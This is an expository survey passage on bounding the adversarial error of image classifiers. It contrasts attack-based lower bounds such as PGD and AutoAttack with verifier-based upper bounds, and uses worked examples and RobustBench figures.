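# Upper and lower bounds on adversarial classification error

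## Adversarial error and what it means to bound it

In machine learning, a classifier is a function that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Its adversarial error is the share of inputs that some small allowed change can make it misclassify. Many classifiers that make few mistakes on ordinary inputs make many on inputs that someone has deliberately altered, even when a person can hardly see the alteration. Mądry and Kolter's 2018 NeurIPS tutorial, *Adversarial Robustness*, shows a photograph of a pig that a network labels "pig" with 91% confidence. Adding a computed pattern of noise, scaled by 0.005, changes the label to "airliner" with 99% confidence.

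Ordinary test error is easy to measure by running the classifier on labelled inputs and counting the mistakes. Adversarial error is much harder to measure because each input has an enormous number of altered versions, and the input counts as an error if the classifier gets any of them wrong. For most networks, nobody can check every version, but it is possible to bound the error from both sides. An attack searches for an altered version that the classifier gets wrong, so the fraction of inputs for which it finds one is a lower bound. A verification method tries to prove that no such version exists, so the fraction of inputs for which it finds no proof is an upper bound.

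### Scores, margins and losses

A neural network that sorts inputs into K classes computes one score, or logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. For an input x whose correct class is y, the margin is the score of y minus the highest other score. The prediction is correct if the margin is positive and wrong if it is negative.

The perturbation set of x contains the inputs that the adversary may substitute for x, normally all points within distance ε of x in a stated norm. The most common choice is the max norm (ℓ∞), which measures the largest change to any single coordinate. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1, the adversary may change each pixel independently by up to a tenth of the range from black to white. The set always includes x itself.

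This set is an assumption about the adversary, and the adversarial error is undefined without it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) calls the norm ball a threat model rather than a complete theory of which images look alike to people. The set must also be small enough that the true class of the input stays the same throughout, since otherwise a changed prediction might be correct. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) states this condition explicitly. Some papers also restrict the set to valid images. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017), for example, keeps only points with every pixel between 0 and 1. A proof that covers the full ball still holds for the restricted set, but an attack that lands outside the valid range no longer counts.

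Two losses appear throughout the subject. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a misclassification and 0 otherwise, so its average is simply the error rate. It is flat almost everywhere, which makes it useless for methods that follow gradients. Training and many attacks therefore use a surrogate loss, usually cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. In terms of the scores s, cross-entropy equals

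log(1 + Σ exp(−(s_y − s_j))), summed over every wrong class j.

A misclassification makes at least one of those exponentials 1 or more, so the cross-entropy is at least log 2, about 0.69. The converse fails when there are more than two classes. Suppose that at one point of the perturbation set a network gives the correct class probability 0.40 and two wrong classes 0.30 each. The prediction is right and the cross-entropy is 0.92. At another point it gives the correct class 0.45 and one wrong class 0.55. The prediction is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.80. A perfect search for the highest cross-entropy would rank the first point above the second and could miss the error. The margin does not have this defect, and Uesato and colleagues use it as the objective of their attacks.

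### The worst case as an objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and training into one formula. Write θ for the network's weights, L for the loss and B(x) for the perturbation set of x. The aim is to

minimise over θ the expected value of [ max of L(θ, x′, y) over all x′ in B(x) ].

The expectation is over inputs x and labels y from the data distribution, and the quantity to be minimised is the robust risk. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change with the highest loss for one input and fixed weights. The outer minimisation is the trainer's problem of choosing weights that keep this worst-case loss small on average. With the 0-1 loss, the inner maximum is 1 if any allowed change causes a misclassification and 0 otherwise, so the robust risk is the adversarial error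 on the whole distribution.

Mądry and Kolter point out in *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, the training chapter of their tutorial notes, that the maximum is inside the minimum, so the adversary moves second and can tailor the attack to the finished weights. A network that is safe in this sense stays safe even if the adversary knows everything about it.

The difficulty of measuring robustness comes from the inner maximisation, which is NP-hard to solve exactly for a general network. The tutorial chapter lists three possible responses. Local search finds a point in the set, and the loss at that point is at most the maximum. Combinatorial methods find the exact maximum, but their running time rises steeply with the size of the network. Relaxations replace the problem with an easier one whose answer is never below the true maximum.

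### From single inputs to two error rates

Take one test input and ask three yes-or-no questions about it. Did the attack find a misclassified point in the perturbation set? Does such a point exist? Did the verifier fail to prove that none exists? A yes to the first implies a yes to the second, since finding a point shows that it exists. A yes to the second implies a yes to the third, since no valid proof can rule out a point that is there. Score each yes as 1 and each no as 0, average over the test set, and the implications become inequalities:

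attack error ≤ adversarial error ≤ certified error.

The attack error is the share of inputs that the attack causes the model to misclassify, and the certified error is the share that the verifier could not prove robust. The range between them is the bracket, and its width is the share of inputs on which both methods failed, so whether the model is robust on those inputs is still unknown.

The chain requires only that both methods work on the same network, test inputs and perturbation set, that the attack's points lie in that set, and that the verifier's proofs are valid. A crude attack or a weak verifier widens the gap between the bounds but does not invalidate them. Uesato and colleagues note that any adversary gives a valid lower bound on the true risk. They also point out that ordinary test error is an unbiased estimate of the error on the whole distribution, while an attack error is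 biased downwards, and testing on more inputs does not remove this bias. More inputs do reduce the sampling error in any test-set figure, but that uncertainty is separate from the gap between the bounds and adds to it.

Because the argument works input by input, results from different methods can be pooled. An input counts as an error if any attack succeeds on it, and as robust if any verifier proves that it is. Tjeng and colleagues give an example on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images. For one small network, an earlier attack gave a lower bound of 11.51% on the error, and an earlier verifier gave an upper bound of 34.77%. Their own method, with a time limit of 20 minutes per image, raised the lower bound to 14.36% and reduced the upper bound to 30.81%. The earlier verifier had proofs for 372 images on which theirs ran out of time, and counting those proofs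 reduces the upper bound to 27.09%.

To certify an input, a verifier must prove that the correct class y scores higher than every wrong class j everywhere in the perturbation set. It computes a lower bound on the gap s_y − s_j for each j and checks that every bound is positive. A negative bound doesn't prove that the input is robust or that it isn't. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) says the verifier might certify a robust input in this position as non-robust, which is misleading because an incomplete verifier never certifies that an input is non-robust. The paper is right that the share of certified inputs depends on both the network's actual robustness and the verifier's tightness, so a high certified error can come from a fragile network or a loose verifier.

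Zhao defines the robust radius of an input as the distance to the nearest point where the prediction changes, without requiring the original prediction to be correct. An input that the network misclassifies in the same way across the whole perturbation set is therefore stable under that definition, but it is still an adversarial error, and a certified error must count it.

### Where "upper" and "lower" change places

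Many papers report accuracy instead of error. Accuracy is one minus error, so upper and lower bounds swap, and an attack gives an upper bound on accuracy. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports accuracy against AutoAttack, a widely used attack, alongside certified accuracy, and notes that the first can never be below the second.

Other papers fix no ε and ask how large a change must be before it causes an error. Attacks then give upper bounds and proofs give lower bounds, the reverse of their roles in bounding error. An attack that succeeds at some distance shows that the minimum distortion is no greater than that distance, while a proof of robustness within a ball shows that the minimum is no smaller than the ball's radius. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) uses both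 conventions in a single paragraph. Its upper bound on the minimum distortion comes from projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeats small gradient steps and returns to the perturbation set after each. This bound is 1.5 to 5 times the verifier's lower bound. The paper also uses PGD to compute its lower bound on error.

| Quantity | An attack gives | A verifier gives |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial error | lower bound | upper bound |
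| Worst-case loss | lower bound | upper bound |
| Robust accuracy | upper bound | lower bound |
| Worst margin in the perturbation set | upper bound | lower bound |
| Smallest harmful distortion | upper bound | lower bound |

An attack can only overestimate a classifier's robustness and a verifier can only underestimate it, whatever the units, so it is safest to check which method produced a number.

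### Two cases with an exact answer

For linear classifiers the inner maximisation has a solution that fits on one line. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, such a classifier computes w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b a constant, and predicts the sign of the result. The margin is y(w·x + b). Let the adversary add δ to the input, with no coordinate of δ larger than ε in size. The margin changes by the sum of the terms y w_i δ_i. No term can be lower than −ε|w_i|, and the adversary can reach that minimum in every coordinate at once by choosing δ_i = −ε y sign(w_i). Hence

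worst margin = y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁, the 1-norm of w, is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The argument contains an attack and a certificate together. The explicit δ shows that the margin can get this low, and the term-by-term inequality shows that it can get no lower. Attack error, adversarial error and certified error coincide.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, applied this to a logistic regression model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. The model's error rate was 1.6% on unaltered images and 99% under attack with ε = 0.25. Because the attack is exact for this model, 99% is the adversarial error itself, not just a lower bound on it. The formula also explains why the increase is so large. If the weights have average magnitude a and the input has n coordinates, the adversary can shift the score by εan. An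 MNIST image has 784 pixels, so at ε = 0.25 the shift is 196 times the average weight magnitude, even though no pixel changes by more than a quarter of its range.

Setting the worst margin to zero gives the size of the smallest perturbation that can change the classification of a correctly classified input, |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁. For distances other than the max norm, Zhao gives the same expression with a different norm of w in the denominator. The logistic loss falls as the margin rises, so its maximum over the perturbation set occurs at the worst margin and equals log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))). Training therefore requires only an ordinary minimisation, with no inner maximisation.

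A single bend in the function is enough to spoil this neatness. Consider a network with one input number x and two hidden neurons. Each neuron is a ReLU, which outputs its argument if that is positive and 0 otherwise:

h1 = relu(x + 1)

h2 = relu(−x − 0.5)

m = 1.5 − 0.5 h1 − 4 h2

Here m is the margin of the correct class. The test input is x = 0, where the margin is 1, and the perturbation set is the interval from −ε to ε. Later sections try each method on this network because its true worst margins are easy to find by hand.

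Between −1 and −0.5, both neurons are active and the margin is 3 + 3.5x. To the right of −0.5, the second neuron is inactive and the margin is 1 − 0.5x. The lowest value on each straight piece is at one of its ends, so it is enough to check the two ends of the interval and the bend at −0.5.

| x | h1 | h2 | margin m |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.25 |
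| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

For ε = 1, the exact worst margin is −0.5, at x = −1, so the input is not robust. For ε = 0.7, the exact worst margin is 0.55, at x = −0.7, so the input is robust. The margin crosses zero at x = −6/7, so the smallest harmful distortion is about 0.857. The attack point at x = −1 alone shows that this distortion is at most 1, and a proof of robustness for ε = 0.7 alone shows that it is more than 0.7.

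Checking every straight piece works here because there are only two. Each additional ReLU can be active or inactive, which may double the number of combinations, and even small MNIST networks have hundreds or thousands of ReLUs.

### Two networks and two very different brackets

Mądry and Kolter's training chapter demonstrates how far apart the two bounds can be. They train small convolutional networks on MNIST and evaluate them with ε = 0.1 in the max norm. The verifier is interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes a lower and an upper value for each neuron through the network. In their code, both the attack and the verifier use the full ball without trimming it to valid pixel values, so both bounds apply to the same perturbation set.

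After ordinary training, a network misclassifies 1.06% of clean images and about 71% of images under a 20-step PGD attack. A second network, trained on the images that PGD produces, has a clean error of 0.85% and an attack error of 2.83%. Variations on the attack give similar errors: 2.58% with a single large step, 2.86% with 40 steps, and 2.84% with a random starting point. Another variant also gives 2.84%; the text describes it as using smaller steps, but the steps in the code are five times as large. By the usual standards of attack testing, this network looks very robust, but its certified error under IBP is 100%, meaning that the verifier cannot prove any test image safe.

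For a third network they put the IBP bound itself into the training loss.

| Network | Clean error | Attack error (PGD, 40 steps) | Certified error (IBP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on PGD examples | 0.85% | 2.86% | 100% |
| Trained on IBP bounds | 5.15% | 7.79% | 9.67% |

Of 10,000 test images, 9,714 are undecided for the network in the first row and 188 for the network in the second. The first network has the lower attack error by almost five percentage points, but the second has the lower certified error by ninety. These bounds do not determine which network has the lower true adversarial error, because the first network's could lie below, inside or above the second's entire range.

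The design of the two networks can hardly be the main cause of the difference in certified error. The network trained on PGD examples shrinks the image in its second layer, while the one trained on IBP bounds does so in its first. The IBP network also trained for 25 passes over the data instead of 10. But during its first five passes, when training used an ε of at most 0.01, it also had a certified error of 100% at ε = 0.1, with a clean error between 1.9% and 3.4%. With only its weights changed, the same network later reached a certified error of 9.67% under the same verifier.

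That leaves two explanations for the 100%. The network trained on PGD examples may have many misclassified points that PGD does not find, or it may be about as robust as it looks while IBP is too loose to prove it. Mądry and Kolter favour the second explanation. They remark that nearly all verifiers of this type give empty results on networks trained without regard to the bounds, and that interval bounds grow looser with each layer. One of their figures supports this. At ε = 0.0001, about a fortieth of one grey level in an 8-bit image, IBP still fails on 2.61% of the test images, although the network misclassifies only 0.85% of them unchanged. So faint a change is unlikely to alter the network's answer on the other 176 images.

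But a loose bound at a tiny ε does not show that the network is safe at ε = 0.1. The agreement among the attacks is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all follow the gradient of the same cross-entropy loss and could all miss the same adversarial examples. Settling the question would require either a different kind of attack that succeeds on many more of the images or a tighter verifier that proves most of them safe.

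## How an attack search gives a lower bound

An attack on one input produces a candidate point, which anyone can check by measuring its distance from the original input and running the network on it once. This check does not depend on how the attack chose the point, so even random guessing gives a valid lower bound on the adversarial error.

Random guessing gives a poor bound. On the example network with ε = 1, the misclassified points run from −1 to −6/7, a fourteenth of the interval, so a uniform guess hits one about 7% of the time. That is tolerable with one coordinate, but images have hundreds or thousands. For a linear classifier with 784 weights of equal size, the worst change moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction and shifts the score by 784 times the effect of one pixel. If the adversary picks +ε or −ε at random for each pixel, most of the effects cancel, and the typical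 shift is only √784 = 28 times the effect of one pixel. Most attacks avoid this cancellation by using the gradient, which gives the harmful direction for every pixel at once.

### One step along the gradient

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is a list of slopes, one per coordinate, and a single backward pass through the network computes all of them. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, moves every coordinate by the full ε in the direction in which the loss rises:

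x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

Mądry and colleagues interpret FGSM as a one-step attempt to solve the inner maximisation. For a linear classifier, the slopes are the same everywhere, so the step reaches the worst case. A network's slopes can vary, but FGSM uses the slopes at x for the whole perturbation set.

On the example network, the margin has slope −0.5 at x = 0, so the loss rises to the right. FGSM therefore jumps to x = 1, where the margin is 0.5 and the prediction is still correct. Because FGSM uses only the slope at 0, it misses the bend at x = −0.5. The margin falls seven times as steeply as x decreases past that point.

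### Repeated steps and restarts

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. With the max norm it works as follows.

1. Start at x, or at a random point of the perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every coordinate by a step size α in the direction in which the loss rises.
4. Project the result back onto the perturbation set, by cutting back any coordinate that is now more than ε from its original value or outside the valid pixel range.
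5. Repeat from line 2 for a fixed number of steps.
6. Restart from a new random point as often as the budget allows, and count an error if any run reaches a misclassified point.

Lines 2 to 4 amount to one formula, in which Π stands for the projection:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) ).

The name says "descent" although the attack climbs, because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.

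On the example network with ε = 1 and α = 0.25, the attack starts from x = 0 and visits 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, while the margin falls to 0.875, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5. The next step reaches 1.25, and the projection returns it to 1. The attack stays there because it has reached the highest loss on its side of the bend. The input therefore counts as robust, even though the network misclassifies x = −1.

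Random starts help here. The attack moves left and reaches −1 if it starts anywhere left of −0.5, but moves right and fails if it starts anywhere right of that point. A uniform start therefore succeeds one time in four, and ten independent starts all fail with probability 0.75¹⁰, about 5.6%. Bringing that below 1% takes 17 starts.

For a real network, nobody knows the success rate of a single start. Mądry and colleagues studied the question by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The runs ended at many points that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher maxima than PGD does, but acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima might exist. If the starting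 points that lead to such a maximum fill a millionth of the perturbation set, 100,000 random starts miss all of them about 90% of the time. Attacks built on branch and bound divide the set systematically instead of relying on random starts.

### What the attack should maximise

An attack that maximizes cross-entropy can still miss errors, even with a better search. In the three-class example of the previous section, the correctly classified output (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) had a higher cross-entropy than the misclassified output (0.45, 0.55, 0), so an attack that keeps only the point with the highest cross-entropy discards the error. Testing every visited point for misclassification would catch the error if the search reached it, but following the gradient may lead the search away from it.

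The range of cross-entropy values that allows such mistakes widens with the number of classes, K. If the cross-entropy is below log 2, or 0.69, the prediction must be right. If it is above log K, the prediction must be wrong, because the correct class has a probability below 1/K and some other class must have more. Between these values, the prediction can be right or wrong. The upper limit, log K, is 2.30 for ten classes and 6.91 for a thousand. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) make the same point with a limiting case in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. An almost uniform output that barely favours the correct class has a cross-entropy near log K, which grows without limit as K increases, while a narrow misclassification between two classes stays near log 2. They use the example in a wider argument that attackers and trainers should optimise different losses.

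The margin loss removes the problem. It is the margin with its sign reversed:

max over j ≠ y of (s_j − s_y).

The margin loss is positive exactly when the network misclassifies the point. Differences between scores equal differences between log-probabilities, so the correct output in the example has a margin loss of log(0.30/0.40) = −0.29. The misclassified output has a margin loss of log(0.55/0.45) = 0.20, so it now correctly ranks higher. Robey and colleagues prove that if the largest value of this loss over the perturbation set is positive, the point that attains it is an adversarial example, and that otherwise no adversarial example exists.

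That guarantee needs the true maximum, and gradient steps may again stop short of it. One reason is that, because of the maximum over j, each step targets the wrong class with the highest current score, even if another class that starts further behind could overtake the correct one more easily. To avoid this, an attack can run a separate search for each wrong class j, maximising s_j − s_y, and keep the best result. Robey and colleagues call their version the Best Targeted Attack, and on leading CIFAR-10 models it matches AutoAttack, the standard collection of attacks described below. The computation required grows with the number of classes, so attacks on datasets with many classes usually target only a few of them.

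In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) compared an untargeted attack with five restarts against the same attack aimed at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn. The targeted version gave lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (the same kind of images in a hundred classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). For one CIFAR-10 model, robust accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted attack and 35.93% under the targeted one. On MNIST, the untargeted version was usually stronger, by up to 1.4 percentage points.

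Cross-entropy also has a numerical weakness. When the network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient becomes so small that computer arithmetic rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 produces this effect without changing any predictions. Croce and Hein found that almost every entry of the gradient was zero for a published CIFAR-10 model trained with a method called neural level sets. An attack using cross-entropy lowered the model's accuracy only from 81.30% on clean images to 79.67%. Dividing the scores by a constant made PGD far more effective.

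The margin loss also changes when the scores are rescaled, so Croce and Hein divide it by another difference of scores. Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) is

DLR = −(s_y − max over j ≠ y of s_j) / (s₍₁₎ − s₍₃₎),

where s₍₁₎ and s₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by a constant multiplies both halves of the fraction, and the constant cancels. The formula needs at least three classes, and the targeted version needs four. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) keeps cross-entropy instead and derives the rescaling of the scores that minimises the relative rounding error in its gradient.

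No single loss is best for every model. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ran 100-step PGD with several losses on 29 highly ranked models. On a CIFAR-10 model that mixes an accurate network with a robust one, cross-entropy gave a robust accuracy of 74.96% and the margin loss gave 69.52%. On a large ImageNet model, the same losses gave 59.47% and 59.31%, and DLR did worse than both at 59.80%. Xie and colleagues propose a loss equal to the highest wrong-class probability minus the correct-class probability, which is also positive exactly when the prediction is wrong. This loss gave the lowest robust accuracy on every model, by an average of 1.22 points on ImageNet.

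### Searching without gradients

Some attacks use only the network's outputs, for example by estimating a slope from two evaluations on opposite sides of the current point. If the two points are far enough apart, the estimate can reflect features that the exact gradient misses. On the example network, the margins at 0.7 and −0.7 are 0.65 and 0.55. The estimated slope at x = 0 is therefore (0.65 − 0.55)/1.4, about +0.07, although the exact slope is −0.5. Using this estimate, the attack moves left, towards the error. After a step to −0.25, it evaluates the network at 0.45 and −0.95, and the network misclassifies the point at −0.95.

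When the input has many coordinates, such a method changes all of them at once in a random pattern of plus and minus signs and averages the resulting gradient estimates over many patterns. Each estimate is noisy, so the attack needs many more evaluations than one that uses backpropagation.

Random search does not use gradients. It proposes a change and keeps it only if the loss rises. Square Attack, the best-known example, changes randomly placed square patches of the image, usually by the full amount ε allows. On the example network, a search that tried only the two ends of the interval would find the error in at most two attempts. On images, random searches need thousands of evaluations and are usually weaker than gradient attacks when the gradients are informative. They are valuable mainly because they can still find errors when gradients are zero or misleading.

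### AutoAttack

Before 2020, research groups usually chose the attack, step size and number of restarts used to test their own defences. Croce and Hein wanted a test that needed no tuning, so they combined four attacks with fixed settings into AutoAttack. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) counts the forward and backward passes that each attack needs for an image on which all four fail.

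| Component | Search | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | untargeted, 100 steps | 200 |
| APGD with DLR | nine target classes, 100 steps each | 1,800 |
| FAB | nine target classes, 100 steps each | 2,727 |
| Square Attack | random search, 5,000 evaluations | 5,000 |

APGD (Auto-PGD) is PGD with an automatic step size. It begins with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole perturbation set, and each update also carries over part of the previous one. The total number of steps determines when the checkpoints occur, and in a run of 100 they come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, APGD halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since then and the step size did not change at that previous checkpoint. After each halving, it resumes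 from the best point so far, so the run moves from broad exploration to local search as the steps shrink.

FAB looks for the smallest change to an input that causes a misclassification. It approximates the boundary between the correct class and a target class by a flat surface, moves towards it and repeats. A misclassified input found this way counts as an error if its distance from the original input is at most ε.

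The choice of loss mattered more than the step rule in Croce and Hein's tests. With cross-entropy loss, the best fixed-step version of PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% over 43 models. Switching to APGD reduced this to 54.00%, and also switching the loss to DLR reduced it to 48.53%. APGD did worse than fixed steps mainly on models with gradient masking, where the fixed step of 2ε often worked best.

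AutoAttack counts an image as an error if any of its four attacks succeeds. To show the benefit of combining the attacks, the table gives robust accuracies in per cent for four CIFAR-10 models from Croce and Hein, with ε = 8/255 or the nearly equal 0.031. A lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Defence | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
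| Extra unlabelled data | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 | 62.5 |
| Neural level sets | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 | 58.6 |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

On the first model, the union of the attacks finds almost no errors that targeted APGD misses. On the k-winners-take-all network, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer, FAB finds no errors and Square Attack, a random search, finds the most. But the other attacks succeed on 194 images where Square Attack fails, out of 10,000 test images.

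Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models from published papers, and AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of them. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The largest drop was on MNIST, from 64.25% to zero. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the original, which came from an evaluation with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. Some of the published figures came from only part of the test set, which may explain small differences but not drops of 30 points.

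They also tested defences that add randomness to the network, taking the average of 20 gradient computations at every APGD step. All nine measured accuracies were lower than the published ones, seven of them by more than 10 points.

The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues did much better than most, with its robust accuracy falling from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. Their conjecture that PGD comes close to the best gradient attack was therefore fairly accurate for their own network, but it did not hold for defences that others had tested with PGD.

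### The leaderboard in 2026

AutoAttack became the standard test for RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper that introduced the leaderboard, invited outside researchers to submit stronger attacks, especially on models for which AutoAttack might be unreliable. The leaderboard therefore lists both a model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack and its lowest robust accuracy under any known attack, and it ranks models by the second figure.

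In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench at ε = 8/255 had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Its attack error is therefore 26.29%, about four times its clean error. The model is a very large network trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. It dates from 2024, as do the newest entries on the list.

The second-place model has a higher score under AutoAttack, 75.28%. It adds an operator called MeanSparse to a robust network to suppress small variations in the network's internal features. An attack that replaces this operator with a smoother function when computing gradients reduces the model's accuracy to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of RobustBench models published in July, still lists this model as the most robust, at 75.28%. The survey takes its accuracies from the AutoAttack column, so its mean of 53.44% for 98 CIFAR-10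 models may also overstate robustness.

Larger corrections occur further down the list. The accuracy of a model based on differential equations falls from 71.28% to 64.20% when attackers also use adversarial examples computed on the network it was built from. The k-winners-take-all network drops from 18.50% to 7.40% with more restarts, mostly of Square Attack. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench's top model has 42.67% under AutoAttack and 42.66% under the best known attack. A MeanSparse model with 44.78% under AutoAttack ranks below it because a stronger attack lowers its accuracy to 42.25%.

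### Errors that AutoAttack misses

Newer general-purpose attacks find only a few more errors on most leading models. One of them, MALT, by Melamed and colleagues, improves the choice of target classes. AutoAttack targets the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, which leaves 990 untried on ImageNet. MALT takes the 100 highest-scoring wrong classes, divides each one's gap to the correct class by the length of that gap's gradient, and runs APGD on the nine classes with the smallest ratios. A class that is 3 points behind but gains 3 points per unit of distance is closer than one that is 2 points behind and gains 1. In two of the paper's ImageNet examples, the successful targets ranked 18th and 52nd by score. Across nine CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models, MALT's robust accuracies were 0 to 0.07 percentage points below AutoAttack's. On CIFAR-100's 10,000 test images, 0.07 points is seven images.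 MALT was also about five times faster on ImageNet.

Xie and colleagues combined an attack on their probability margin with targeted APGD. On all 29 of their models, this gave a robust accuracy 0.02 to 0.15 percentage points lower than AutoAttack's, in a quarter of the time. They then ran a sequence of 17 attacks on ten leading CIFAR-10 models. For nine of them, robust accuracy was 0.07 to 0.18 points lower than with AutoAttack. For the tenth, which mixes an accurate network with a robust one, it fell by 0.99 points, from 68.06% to 67.07%. In April 2026 RobustBench still listed 68.06% as the best known result for that model. If RobustBench used the 17-attack results, the model would drop from eighth place to tenth.

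*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), the most recent comparison, compares AutoAttack with ensembles of attacks that, like FAB, search for the smallest distortion that causes a misclassification. With a budget of 12,000 queries, the robust accuracy the ensembles find for four of the models ranges from 0.1 points above AutoAttack's figure to 1.2 points below it, depending on the model and the setting. In several settings the two agree to within 0.1 points.

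Running a reduced version of AutoAttack can matter as much as these improvements. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits FAB and cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40 to save computation, and its robust accuracies are about 0.5 points higher than RobustBench's. This is harmless when every model in a comparison gets the same reduced test, but the results should not be compared with those from the full test.

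Only a certificate can limit how many errors all the attacks miss. One CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has such a certificate. Its robust accuracy is 32.64% under AutoAttack, and a verifier proves that its true robust accuracy is at least 32.24%, so AutoAttack can have missed errors on at most 0.40% of the test images. The model trades away clean accuracy for this guarantee, reaching only 44.73%. The leaderboard gives no such guarantee for its top models, so their true adversarial error could be well above the error found by attacks.

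## Checking whether an attack has underestimated the error

When an attack finds no misclassified point for an input, either none exists or the attack missed one. The attack error alone does not show which is true. Comparing it with the results of other attacks can reveal that it is too low, and such comparisons have overturned many published claims of robustness.

### Surrogate risk and obscurity

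Uesato and colleagues gave names to the quantities involved. Let f be one particular attack, and let f(θ, x, y) be the point it returns for the input x. The surrogate adversarial risk is the expected loss at that point:

R̂(θ, f) = expected value of L(θ, f(θ, x, y), y).

The robust risk R(θ) is the same expectation with the highest loss in the perturbation set in place of the loss at the attack's point. The model's obscurity to the attack is the difference:

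obscurity(θ, f) = R(θ) − R̂(θ, f).

With the 0-1 loss, obscurity is the share of inputs for which a misclassified point exists but the attack fails to return one. Uesato and colleagues call a model transparent if some computationally efficient attack leaves little obscurity.

Obscurity is never negative, because the loss at one point of the set cannot exceed the maximum over the set. This causes the downward bias described earlier. Averaging over more inputs reduces the sampling error in an ordinary test loss, but it cannot remove this bias, because no input has a negative obscurity to offset the positive ones.

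Nobody can compute obscurity without knowing the robust risk, but a second attack g gives a lower bound on it. Since R(θ) is at least R̂(θ, g),

obscurity(θ, f) ≥ R̂(θ, g) − R̂(θ, f).

If g finds errors on 30% of inputs and f on 10%, then f has missed errors on at least 20% of inputs. Most of the checks below apply this inequality with different choices of g.

An attack can underestimate the error because of the loss it maximises as well as the way it searches. Xia, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, measured both effects on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with ε = 0.024. PGD with cross-entropy left an accuracy of 62.3%. Adding four attacks transferred from other networks reduced this only to 61.9%, but repeating all five attacks with 21 other losses reduced it to 56.5%. The paper's final accuracy of 0.9% is not comparable,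 because the researchers also added other norms and spatial distortions, which enlarge the perturbation set instead of improving the search within it.

### Gradient masking

A model has gradient masking if its gradients are useless to an attack although misclassified points remain. Rounding can cause this. If the example network first rounds its input to the nearest multiple of 0.1, its margin becomes a step function with zero slope except at the jumps, so PGD never leaves its starting point. For ε = 1, rounding slightly enlarges the misclassified range, which now runs from −1 to −0.85, but a random start succeeds only if it lands in that range. The probability of success falls from 25% to 7.5%, so the network wrongly appears more robust.

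*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking caused by a defence's design. It describes three forms and a way to overcome each.

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because of an operation such as rounding or because of numerical instability. The remedy is to run the real network forwards but replace the troublesome operation with a smooth one when computing the gradient. They call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). For the rounding network, it is enough to ignore the rounding on the way back, and PGD then succeeds from 22.5% of starting points.
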